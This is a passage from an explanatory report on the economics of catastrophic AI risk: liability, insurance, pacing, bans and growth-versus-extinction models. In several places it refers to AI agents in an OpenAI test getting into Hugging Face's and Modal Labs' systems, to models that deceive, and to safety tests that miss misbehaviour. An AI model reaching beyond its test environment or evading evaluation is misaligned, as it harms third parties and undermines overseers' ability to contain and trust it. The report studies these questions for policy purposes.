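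Critics also object that only 15% of the people contacted took part, and that worried researchers may have been keener to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, had received funding from Open Philanthropy and other groups known for taking AI doom seriously.

Katja Grace answers both objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. A comparable survey of AI researchers got a response rate of 4%. The strongest evidence is that participants who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to spread alarm. On funding, Grace says money for such work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason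 to please anyone. Outsiders can't easily check that, but the result among the less interested participants doesn't depend on it.

Other groups give lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. AI experts in the same study gave 3%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so expertise in building AI may not help much in estimating this risk.

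The survey shows that worry about the risk extends beyond a fringe of the field, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. Despite this concern, respondents were divided over whether progress should slow down. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

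### Who pays for a catastrophe

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. If a customer uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, but neither the customer nor the developer considered them when agreeing on a price. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that holds a model back to make it safer risks losing customers to its rivals. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

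Lawsuits are the traditional remedy, and in theory they work very well. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the reasoning. Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The total cost to society is the spending plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

Society does best when this total is as small as possible, which means spending more on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. A firm that never has to pay for accidents considers only *x*, so it spends nothing. But if the law makes it pay *h* whenever it causes an accident, its expected costs become *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the same as society's, and it chooses the right amount of care out of self-interest. Nobody in government has to know which precautions work, because the court only has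 to measure the damage afterwards. This is a large part of liability's appeal to people who distrust regulators.

However, this assumes that the firm can pay and that its victims will sue. If the firm has assets of *y* and the probability of a lawsuit is *q*, it will minimise something smaller:

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is less)

A firm that could do more damage than it can pay for is called judgment-proof. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, further harm doesn't change the firm's calculation.

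In May 2026 Dean Ball, who opposes almost all other AI regulation, applied this to AI in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*. He imagined someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that caused $5 trillion in damage. Anthropic was worth $800 billion at the time, so a court that took the whole company could recover only 16% of the loss.

Suppose Anthropic could spend $10 billion on a precaution that would cut the chance of this attack by half a percentage point, perhaps from 1% to 0.5%. The expected savings are:

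- for society, 0.005 × $5 trillion = $25 billion
- for Anthropic, 0.005 × $800 billion = $4 billion

The precaution costs $10 billion and gives society safety worth $25 billion, but the company would lose $6 billion by taking it, so a company that cares only about its own value skips it.

Anthropic has since become more valuable. The Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026. At that value the precaution saves the company $8.75 billion, which is still less than it costs, and the company would need to be worth $2 trillion to break even. The very largest technology companies therefore have a stronger incentive to take such precautions than a start-up with an equally dangerous model, which counts against the hope that more competition from small developers will make AI safer.

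These figures overstate the effect of liability because they assume that victims would certainly sue and win. If the chance of that were one half, the saving at $800 billion would be only $2 billion. On the other hand, the figures assume that the company considers only money. Executives may also fear a disaster for its own sake, and in an extinction they would die with everyone else. That gives them a strong reason to be careful, but their own lives are a tiny part of what would be at stake.

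### When rules beat lawsuits

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983), works out when a safety standard does better than liability. Liability can fail because firms know how much harm they could do but may not have to pay for it. A regulator can force them to take care, but it doesn't know which firms are the dangerous ones, so it has to set the same standard for all of them.

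In a hypothetical example, two firms each face an accident probability of 1/(1 + x), where *x* is their spending on care in millions of dollars. An accident would do $4 million of harm at the safer firm and $196 million at the riskier one. The best uniform standard would require each firm to spend $9 million on care, the amount that would suit a firm where an accident would do average harm.

| | Safer firm spends | Riskier firm spends | Total cost to society |
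|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1m | $13m | $30m |
| Liability, each firm has $16m | $1m | $3m | $55m |
| Liability, each firm has $100m | $1m | $9m | $31.6m |
| Uniform standard | $9m | $9m | $38m |

With a standard, the safer firm wastes money and the riskier firm does too little. The standard is still far better than liability when the firms are poor, because the riskier firm then has almost nothing to lose, but liability is better when they are richer. Shavell proves more generally that regulation is better if firms have few enough assets, are unlikely enough to be sued, or are similar enough that one standard suits them all.

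Shavell also shows that using both regulation and liability is often best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would otherwise need, because the fear of lawsuits will lead the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if firms have too little to lose in a lawsuit, none of them will exceed the standard and adding liability achieves nothing, as in the table when each firm has $16 million.

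In a companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists four considerations that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers understand their models better than officials do, which favours liability over regulation for AI. But a catastrophe could cause more damage than a developer could pay for, which favours regulation. Developers might also escape lawsuits because victims might never learn which model an attacker used, and this favours regulation too. It is less clear which approach has lower administrative costs. Inspectors cost money every year, while courts cost money only after something has gone wrong, but there are few frontier developers to inspect.

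Liability works better for everyday harms such as biased hiring, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay its victims and they can usually find it. The economic case for targeted safety rules is that they can cover harms where the company couldn't pay or victims couldn't identify it.

The model also shows a gap in the safety-focused case. Shavell assumes that the regulator may not know which firms are dangerous but does know how much an extra dollar of care reduces the chance of an accident. Nobody knows this for frontier AI, so a law could require Anthropic to spend $10 billion on something that doesn't work. Shavell's model covers one case in which the state knows something that firms don't. Security agencies might well know more than a developer about who is trying to build a biological weapon, but they are unlikely to know more about why an AI agent misbehaves.

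### Insurance, punitive damages and reputation

People who accept the problem but dislike regulation have other remedies to try first.

The government could require developers to buy insurance. In Ball's example, suppose Anthropic had to carry $1.2 trillion of cover. Together, the company and its insurer would then have $2 trillion to lose, and the precaution would save them $10 billion, exactly what it costs. The insurer would pass on its share of the saving through a lower premium, so Anthropic would have a reason to take the precaution without any official telling it to.

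Full coverage would require an insurer that could pay the $1.2 trillion. Insurers manage large risks by spreading them over many policyholders who are unlikely to claim at the same time, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a worldwide cyberattack would also trigger claims on many other policies. The insurer would also have to recognize when a precaution had cut the probability of an unprecedented event from 1% to 0.5%. It would probably need inspectors inside the company, and compulsory insurance would then start to resemble regulation by a private firm. A smaller policy is more practical and would still make the developer somewhat more careful.

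Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, could help after a smaller accident but not after the catastrophe itself, because Anthropic could no more pay $50 trillion than $5 trillion. Suppose the same $10 billion precaution would also cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by ten percentage points. If the company expected a court to add a $60 billion penalty for that accident, the precaution would be worth another $6 billion to it. Added to the original $4 billion, that would be just enough to justify the precaution's $10 billion cost.

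This is a clever way around the judgment-proof problem, because the company pays for the large risk while it is still solvent. It works only if small accidents come first and have the same causes as large ones. American courts would also have to award 60 times the harm, but in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The Hugging Face incident, perhaps the clearest warning so far, did too little damage to support a large award.

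Reputation does have some effect. OpenAI paused training after the incident even though this was expensive and no law required it. Anthropic has long hoped for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. But customers can't easily see how safe a model is, particularly if its testers can't either. And a firm worth $800 billion can lose no more than that from lawsuits and departing customers combined. Reputation therefore has the same limit as liability, although it may still do a lot to prevent accidents that a company could survive.

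None of the three provides enough safety against the largest harms, although an insurance requirement combined with outside inspection comes reasonably close. The case for binding rules is strongest for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, and it weakens steadily as the possible harm gets smaller.

### From targeted rules to a ban

Safety-focused people who accept all of this still disagree about how much to restrict. A rule can govern the care a developer takes, by requiring it to test its models, or the amount of activity, by limiting how fast it may build more powerful ones. Shavell's 2005 survey helps explain why someone might want both kinds of rule.

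Most accident law makes a firm pay only if it was negligent. A firm that takes proper care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when deciding how much of an activity to do. In Shavell's standard example, careful drivers still cause some accidents, and they will drive too much if they never pay for them. Similarly, an AI developer could pass every required test and still be moving too fast if a serious risk remains after all the known precautions.

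Rodriguez compares two ways to deal with this. Under a system of checkpoints, a company could keep improving its models until one became dangerously capable, for example at hacking. The company would then have to prove it could control that model before going further. Checkpoints cause almost no delay if the company can show that its model is safe, but they depend on safety tests that, as Astra's testers found, can't always be trusted. They may also come too late, since the dangerous model would already exist and someone could steal it.

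A speed limit would apply earlier. Governments could cap the computing power used to train any one model and raise the cap slowly. But the cap would limit progress less as developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly after using a fraction of the computing power.

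Pacing gained support quickly over the summer of 2026. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that senior executives were among the employees who signed the 28 July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A few days later the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories worried about intense competition while AI was beginning to automate AI research.

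The letter had asked only for the means to slow down, but by September Amodei wanted to use them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models because of the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He says recursive self-improvement has driven much faster progress since about the summer.

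Amodei also writes that he did not support earlier calls for a pause because, in 2023, nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thus supplies a premise missing from many arguments for delay, an account of how extra time would make AI safer.

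He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, and they look at how it trains models as well as at the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
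2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law is suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei insists that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China while democracies slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind, quickly agreed with him. In November, Amodei followed the essay with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

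Anthropic's motives are open to suspicion because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and might have gained from rules that held back its competitors. But a company that only wanted an advantage would be unlikely to invite permanent inspectors into its own offices before its rivals had to accept them. The proposal's more serious weakness is that the evaluators might find a problem that nobody knows how to fix. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Smith quotes, admitted in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

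People who find such statements decisive may prefer a ban. Smith reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill that would ban superintelligence and imprison anyone working on it for 20 years. Representative Greg Casar of Texas is its other sponsor. Such a ban need not take away any existing product. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could keep using today's models, which could still transform science and medicine.

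The economics of externalities can justify a ban, but only on strong assumptions. In Shavell's framework, an activity should grow as long as the benefit of a little more of it exceeds the cost of care plus the harm that care can't prevent. A complete ban is right if even the first small amount of the activity fails that test. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases can support a ban on these grounds only if they think the remaining risk is very large, or at least that no affordable precaution will reduce it soon. A person can accept every premise of the safety-focused case and still reject that assessment of the risk, so supporting mandatory testing doesn't commit anyone to supporting Sanders.

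### Making society more resilient instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that criminals could misuse AI but would rather strengthen society than restrict developers. They explain why in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published in AI as Normal Technology.

Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effects on jobs will be slow, and points to low unemployment and ordinary economic growth. He is much more worried about safety. By their account, he argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because its dangerous abilities emerge unexpectedly, so even developers don't know what a new model will be able to do. Governments may then have to take the extraordinary step of stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. His views on jobs and safety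 are consistent, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because attackers, unlike businesses, don't have to reorganise before they get much out of AI.

They complain that Thompson never defines "extraordinary" and offer three tests of their own. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses the normal process of government. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

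Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to restricting the spread of AI is practical. Governments have had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The basic techniques are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

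Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if restrictions delay the spread of the technology by only a few months, governments should concentrate on preparing for when everyone has it. They think governments neglect this preparation because it requires a lot of ordinary, competent policymaking, and pressuring a few AI companies is easier to justify. They warn that this neglect will eventually force governments into harsher measures that work less well.

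This argument is powerful against trying to keep a capability secret forever, but less so against the milder rules that many safety-focused people want. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves put voluntary government testing before release low on their scale, and say it could give defenders time to prepare if officials did it well. A few months would make a big difference to a hospital that needs to repair its software. A testing law passed by Congress would also avoid one of their three complaints, since it would go through the normal process of government.

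The choice between careful developers and a resilient society is also partly false. Shavell's survey covers accidents that both sides can help prevent, such as collisions between cars and pedestrians, where the best outcome usually requires some care from each. He also shows that victims who expect full compensation have no reason to protect themselves, which favours resilience. A hospital that relies on suing the developer, for example, might leave its own systems exposed.

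Thompson's worry about unexpected abilities remains, because it is hard to prepare for an attack that nobody has foreseen. But the Hugging Face incident doesn't fit his remedy well either. It happened during a test at OpenAI, so a ban on selling dangerous models would not have prevented it. Better defences at Hugging Face and Modal Labs might have kept the agents out of those companies' systems, but only OpenAI could have contained them in the first place.

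## How much risk of extinction faster growth is worth

Accelerationists count the people who would die waiting for AI's benefits, and safety-focused people count those who would die in a catastrophe. Growth economists include both, along with income, in a single calculation. They ask how large a chance of extinction a society should accept to become much richer or live much longer. All their models treat growth as good, but the results of some support great caution and those of others support speed.

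### A one-off gamble

Suppose AI would permanently multiply everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) by *k*, but with probability *p* it would kill everyone instead. Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of consuming *c*. Today's consumption is 1, and death has a utility of zero. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p) × u(k) > u(1)

so the highest acceptable risk is

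p = 1 − u(1) ÷ u(k)

Putting numbers into this requires an estimate of how good life already is compared with having more to spend. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes one in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024). A typical official value for the life of a 40-year-old American is about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. That is roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year, so u(1), the value of a year of life at today's consumption, is about 6, in units where 1% more consumption today adds 0.01.

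The economist also needs to know how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which the coefficient of relative risk aversion measures. If it is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount:

u(c) = 6 + ln c

highest acceptable risk = ln k ÷ (6 + ln k)

For a tenfold rise in consumption this is 2.30 ÷ 8.30, or about 28%. If the coefficient is 2, the formulas become

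u(c) = 7 − 1/c

highest acceptable risk = (1 − 1/k) ÷ (7 − 1/k)

and the same tenfold rise justifies a risk of only 0.9 ÷ 6.9, or about 13%.

| Consumption multiplied by | Risk aversion 1 (logarithmic) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 | 43% | 23% | 14% | 8% |
| infinity | 100% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

With logarithmic utility, a second tenfold rise in wealth is worth as much as the first, so a large enough rise can justify almost any risk. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, utility can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Their utility is already 6, so they can gain at most 1 and should never accept more than a one-in-seven risk of extinction.

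The risk people should accept also depends on their income. If the coefficient stays at 2 and the gamble offers everyone ten times their current consumption, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 26%, and someone who consumes twice the average should accept up to 6%. A poor country might sensibly take a gamble that a rich one would refuse, but extinction would kill people in both.

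It is hard to say which column of the table is right. The economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner treat 1.5 as a central estimate in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Economists get such estimates from the choices people make, such as how much to save or work, at incomes they have some experience of. Nobody has observed a whole society become a hundred times richer, so the bottom rows of the table extrapolate well beyond the data.

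### Growth and longer lives

Jones turns the gamble into a choice about how long to run a dangerous AI. In his first model, each year of use makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life < annual growth

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. At today's value the left side is 1% × 6, or 6%, so society should go ahead. Life then becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of it is worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction has reached 33%. With a coefficient of 2 it takes four and a half years, which makes people 57% richer at a 4% risk.

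If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 12%, and society should never switch the AI on, whichever coefficient is right. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". The policy in this model changes from decades of use to an immediate shutdown within a range of risk that no survey or experiment can narrow down.

His second model is more realistic because it compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year rather than a standstill. In it, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when people first use it. If they survive, growth rises to 10%, and AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

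| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk for faster growth alone | Faster growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption alone | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For anyone with a coefficient of 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than unlimited wealth, because a bigger income can raise utility only up to a limit. An extra year of life adds a full year of utility, measured in the same units as the years that extinction would take away.

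Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and a 1% annual death rate brings the total to 2%. One unit of utility a year forever is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. Someone could therefore accept a 25% chance of extinction in exchange for the lower death rate and be no worse off. Faster growth accounts for the rest of the 29%.

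Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model. With a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations live longer too.

This figure assumes that a society that turns AI down never gets the longer lives, so it has to choose between a large risk now and an ordinary lifespan for ever. A real society might wait ten years and get the same benefits at a lower risk. Jones acknowledges that delay could be best while the risk is still falling. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the option of a pause for safety work. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and a pause of some length is now the best choice in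 cases where it wasn't before.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse and would set lower limits on the acceptable risk.

### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much safety is worth. He starts with a simple calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person of $85,000. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a death risk of roughly 0.3%.

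By the same reasoning, a safety rule that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 per American, even without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

Jones then builds a model to find the best level of spending on AI safety. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. In the March 2025 draft, Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of its output on AI safety every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%, but it is zero in a third of them.

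The baseline figure doesn't fit Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but the resulting reduction in risk, a third of a percentage point, is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to use decades of income for spending but years for the value of life, which overstates the return on safety spending about tenfold. With consistent units, the baseline case justifies no spending at all, because a year's output would buy a reduction in risk worth only $25,000 per person. If the risk were 5%, the lower of the two medians that AI researchers gave in 2023, the same assumptions would justify spending several per cent of output a year.

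The simple calculation still holds despite this problem, but it gives only the value of reducing risk, not how much a policy would reduce it. No one, including Jones, has evidence on how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes. Jones assumes that all levels of effectiveness, from almost none to almost complete, are equally likely. An economist who thinks audits accomplish little could accept the $10 million figure and still oppose them.

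### Slow adoption when damage is irreversible

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make a case for caution that does not depend on the curvature of utility. The planner in their model is risk-neutral and maximises output minus damage.

In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will prove disastrous. If it does, it causes damage worth between one and five times the output of each sector using it, and half of those sectors can't switch back. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the planner lowers the estimated danger from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

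The planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm and adds the others as confidence grows. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years, because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also shifts more of the benefits into the distant future, where a few years' delay makes little difference to their total value.

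Private firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal remedy is a separate tax for each sector. If that is too complicated, the government can do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record.

Two assumptions matter here. The first is that society learns about the danger equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly from use, as Barnett argues, slow adoption also slows learning. Acemoglu and Lensman say early adoption might be useful as an experiment for this reason. The economist Joshua Gans, who also studies how societies learn about harm, finds that liability after the event works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. However, the judgment-proof problem limits how far that finding could apply to a catastrophe.

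The second assumption is that a disaster would make the new technology do more harm than good. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that the damage is smaller than the benefits, the odd result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

The model supports a rule like keeping AI out of power stations for longer than out of marketing departments. It is less applicable to frontier developers, because a slow rollout doesn't prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face incident.

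### Why faster growth might be safer

All these models treat a world without AI as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a serious mistake, because people can already make nuclear weapons and engineer viruses. If existing technology carries some risk of catastrophe every year, then halting technological progress means running that risk every year until a catastrophe happens.

State risk is the annual risk of extinction at a given level of technology, and it accumulates over the years spent at that level. Suppose engineered viruses carry a 0.2% annual chance of extinction until somebody invents a complete defence, which is 100 years away at the present rate of progress. The chance of extinction before then is about 18%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the defence arrives in 50 years and the chance falls to under 10%.

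A second effect is that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they are willing to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, under good policy, the annual risk can rise as dangerous technologies arrive and later fall as safety spending catches up. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar path economists have suggested for pollution. Faster growth makes the safe, rich period arrive sooner.

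The curve comes down fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk aversion is above 1. Risk aversion above 1 also makes Jones cautious. It puts a ceiling on utility, so extra wealth eventually adds little, which gives rich societies less reason to gamble for more and more reason to spend on safety. An economist therefore can't tell from the coefficient of risk aversion alone whether to favour speed.

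In their own simulation, faster growth only slightly improves humanity's chance of long-run survival. That chance is about 65% if the annual risk today is 0.1%, and a sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

### Where Jones and Trammell disagree

Jones's models describe transition risk, which comes from taking a new step and not from living with what already exists. Switching on the first superintelligent system might be such a step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover this case with a number ζ (zeta), which describes how the annual danger responds to the speed of development. If development goes twice as fast, the annual danger is multiplied by 2^ζ but lasts half as long, so the total is multiplied by

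2^ζ ÷ 2 = 2^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, speed has no direct effect on total risk, because each step is equally dangerous whenever someone takes it. Doubling the speed raises total risk by 41% if ζ is 1.5 and lowers it by 29% if ζ is 0.5. People who want pacing are in effect claiming that ζ is above 1, since a company in a hurry does less safety work for each step.

So the two sides don't really disagree about the mathematics. They disagree about what happens if society says no. Jones assumes that refusing AI leaves people safe with ordinary growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that refusing leaves them exposed to every other danger. Their difference can be added to the original gamble, with consumption rising tenfold and a coefficient of 2. If there is a 10% chance that something else will destroy humanity, and successful AI would remove that danger completely, the highest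 acceptable risk from AI goes up from 13% to

1 − (0.9 × 6) ÷ 6.9 = 22%

That is a substantial change, but it depends on AI removing all the other dangers and adding no lasting ones. AI that makes it easier to engineer a virus would increase state risk instead.

The result about speed also applies to an acceleration of all technology at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument therefore doesn't count against a rule that slows frontier AI but leaves vaccine research at full speed. They say that supporters of safety should choose targeted measures that do little damage to progress in general. They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and they name Andreessen's manifesto as an example of a position it doesn't support. In their model, growth reduces risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

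Some readers have drawn broader conclusions from the paper, such as the claim in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a newsletter article for business executives, that risk "is outrun" and not eliminated by waiting. That is true of state risk, but waiting can reduce transition risk if it makes the next step safer.

The case for speed is weakest where it relies on good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances, as might happen if a government needs ten years to build a competent agency. In that example, a large enough acceleration turns a chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Rivalry between countries is another difficulty. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that fear of being conquered can make countries take terrible risks,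 however rich they are.

The December 2025 version of the paper keeps the main conclusion that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Nobody knows whether frontier AI in 2026 is improving faster or slower than that rate.

### The best timing for people now alive

Nick Bostrom, whose argument about future lives Barnett rejects, considers only existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die of something if medicine doesn't improve.

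On this view the acceptable risk can be enormous. Suppose an average person has 40 years left, and would have 1,000 if superintelligence cured ageing. Counting only years of life, the gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p) × 1,000 > 40

which allows a risk of up to 96%. Discounting the distant future lowers this number, and so does the reasonable view that the nine-hundredth year is worth less than the next one.

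Even a patient who is willing to have the operation should wait if waiting is safe and the surgeons are improving quickly. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, when researchers have the real system to study. This is fairly close to Amodei's reason for wanting extra time now rather than in 2023.

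Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. One danger is a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that builds up during the pause and lets companies race ahead when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this overhang and finds that it can either raise or lower risk. While a laboratory waits, it still faces the danger from the model it already has, but it later passes through the remaining stages more quickly and so spends less time exposed to their dangers. In one example, an early pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, but a pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. The benefit depends on danger rising in proportion to speed (ζ = 1). If danger rises more steeply, catching up faster could add risk.

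The risk also depends on who pauses. In the baseline case of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a two-year pause that all sides observe leaves a 6.7% chance of catastrophe, while the best pause by the leader alone leaves 29%. These figures depend on assumed danger levels and are not forecasts, but they show why economists who agree about the value of delay may still disagree about a national law.

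### Opposite policies from the same model

Two economists might both favour growth, use Jones's second model with a coefficient of 2, and put the chance that AI causes extinction at 5%. The first expects AI to bring 10% growth but no great advance in medicine. The highest risk she would accept is 4.9%, so she narrowly opposes going ahead. The second expects the same growth and a doubling of life expectancy. His limit is 29%, so he supports going ahead.

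In the same model, the second economist should wait a year if doing so would lower the risk from 5% to about 4.4%. He can think AI is well worth the present risk and still want a law that delays it for a year. If he believes the delay wouldn't lower the risk, he should oppose that law, even if his views on growth, the value of life and the size of the danger are the same.

The answer therefore depends most on how much AI would improve health, how dangerous it would be to refuse AI, and how much risk a particular delay or rule would remove. The shape of the utility function matters a great deal if AI mostly makes people richer, but much less if it lets them live longer.

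The probability of extinction has to come from outside the models. Acemoglu and Lensman take a 10% median from an earlier survey of AI researchers and double it to allow for lesser disasters. Jones's 2025 paper cites the 2023 survey but uses a lower figure to be conservative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 0.1% a year comes from a report on climate change. The policy depends on both the limit and the estimate of the risk, so a precise-looking limit of 4.9% is little help to someone whose estimate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%.

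Researchers can at least investigate the effect of delay by recording how often new safety methods catch a misbehaving agent, and whether last year's methods still work on this year's models. If the methods are improving faster than the models, a year's delay helps less than it seems to, because the methods would catch up anyway. If they are falling behind, a pause gives them a chance to recover, provided that safety research continues while model development stops.

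## Why regulation can fail even where markets do

A case for regulation has to show both that the market supplies too little safety and that real officials would do better. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow for skipping the second step. Arrow had argued that private firms invest too little in invention, and concluded that the government or some other non-profit body ought to pay for more. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants and then gives the prize to the other.

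Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for judging a real market against an unattainable ideal. He wanted economists to compare institutions that could exist.

The earlier example of a precaution that costs $10 billion and saves society $25 billion shows what difference this makes. A regulator who orders the developer to take it leaves society $15 billion better off. Now suppose the regulator can't tell it apart from other $10 billion precautions that achieve nothing, and picks the right one with probability *r*. The expected gain, in billions of dollars, is

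25r − 10

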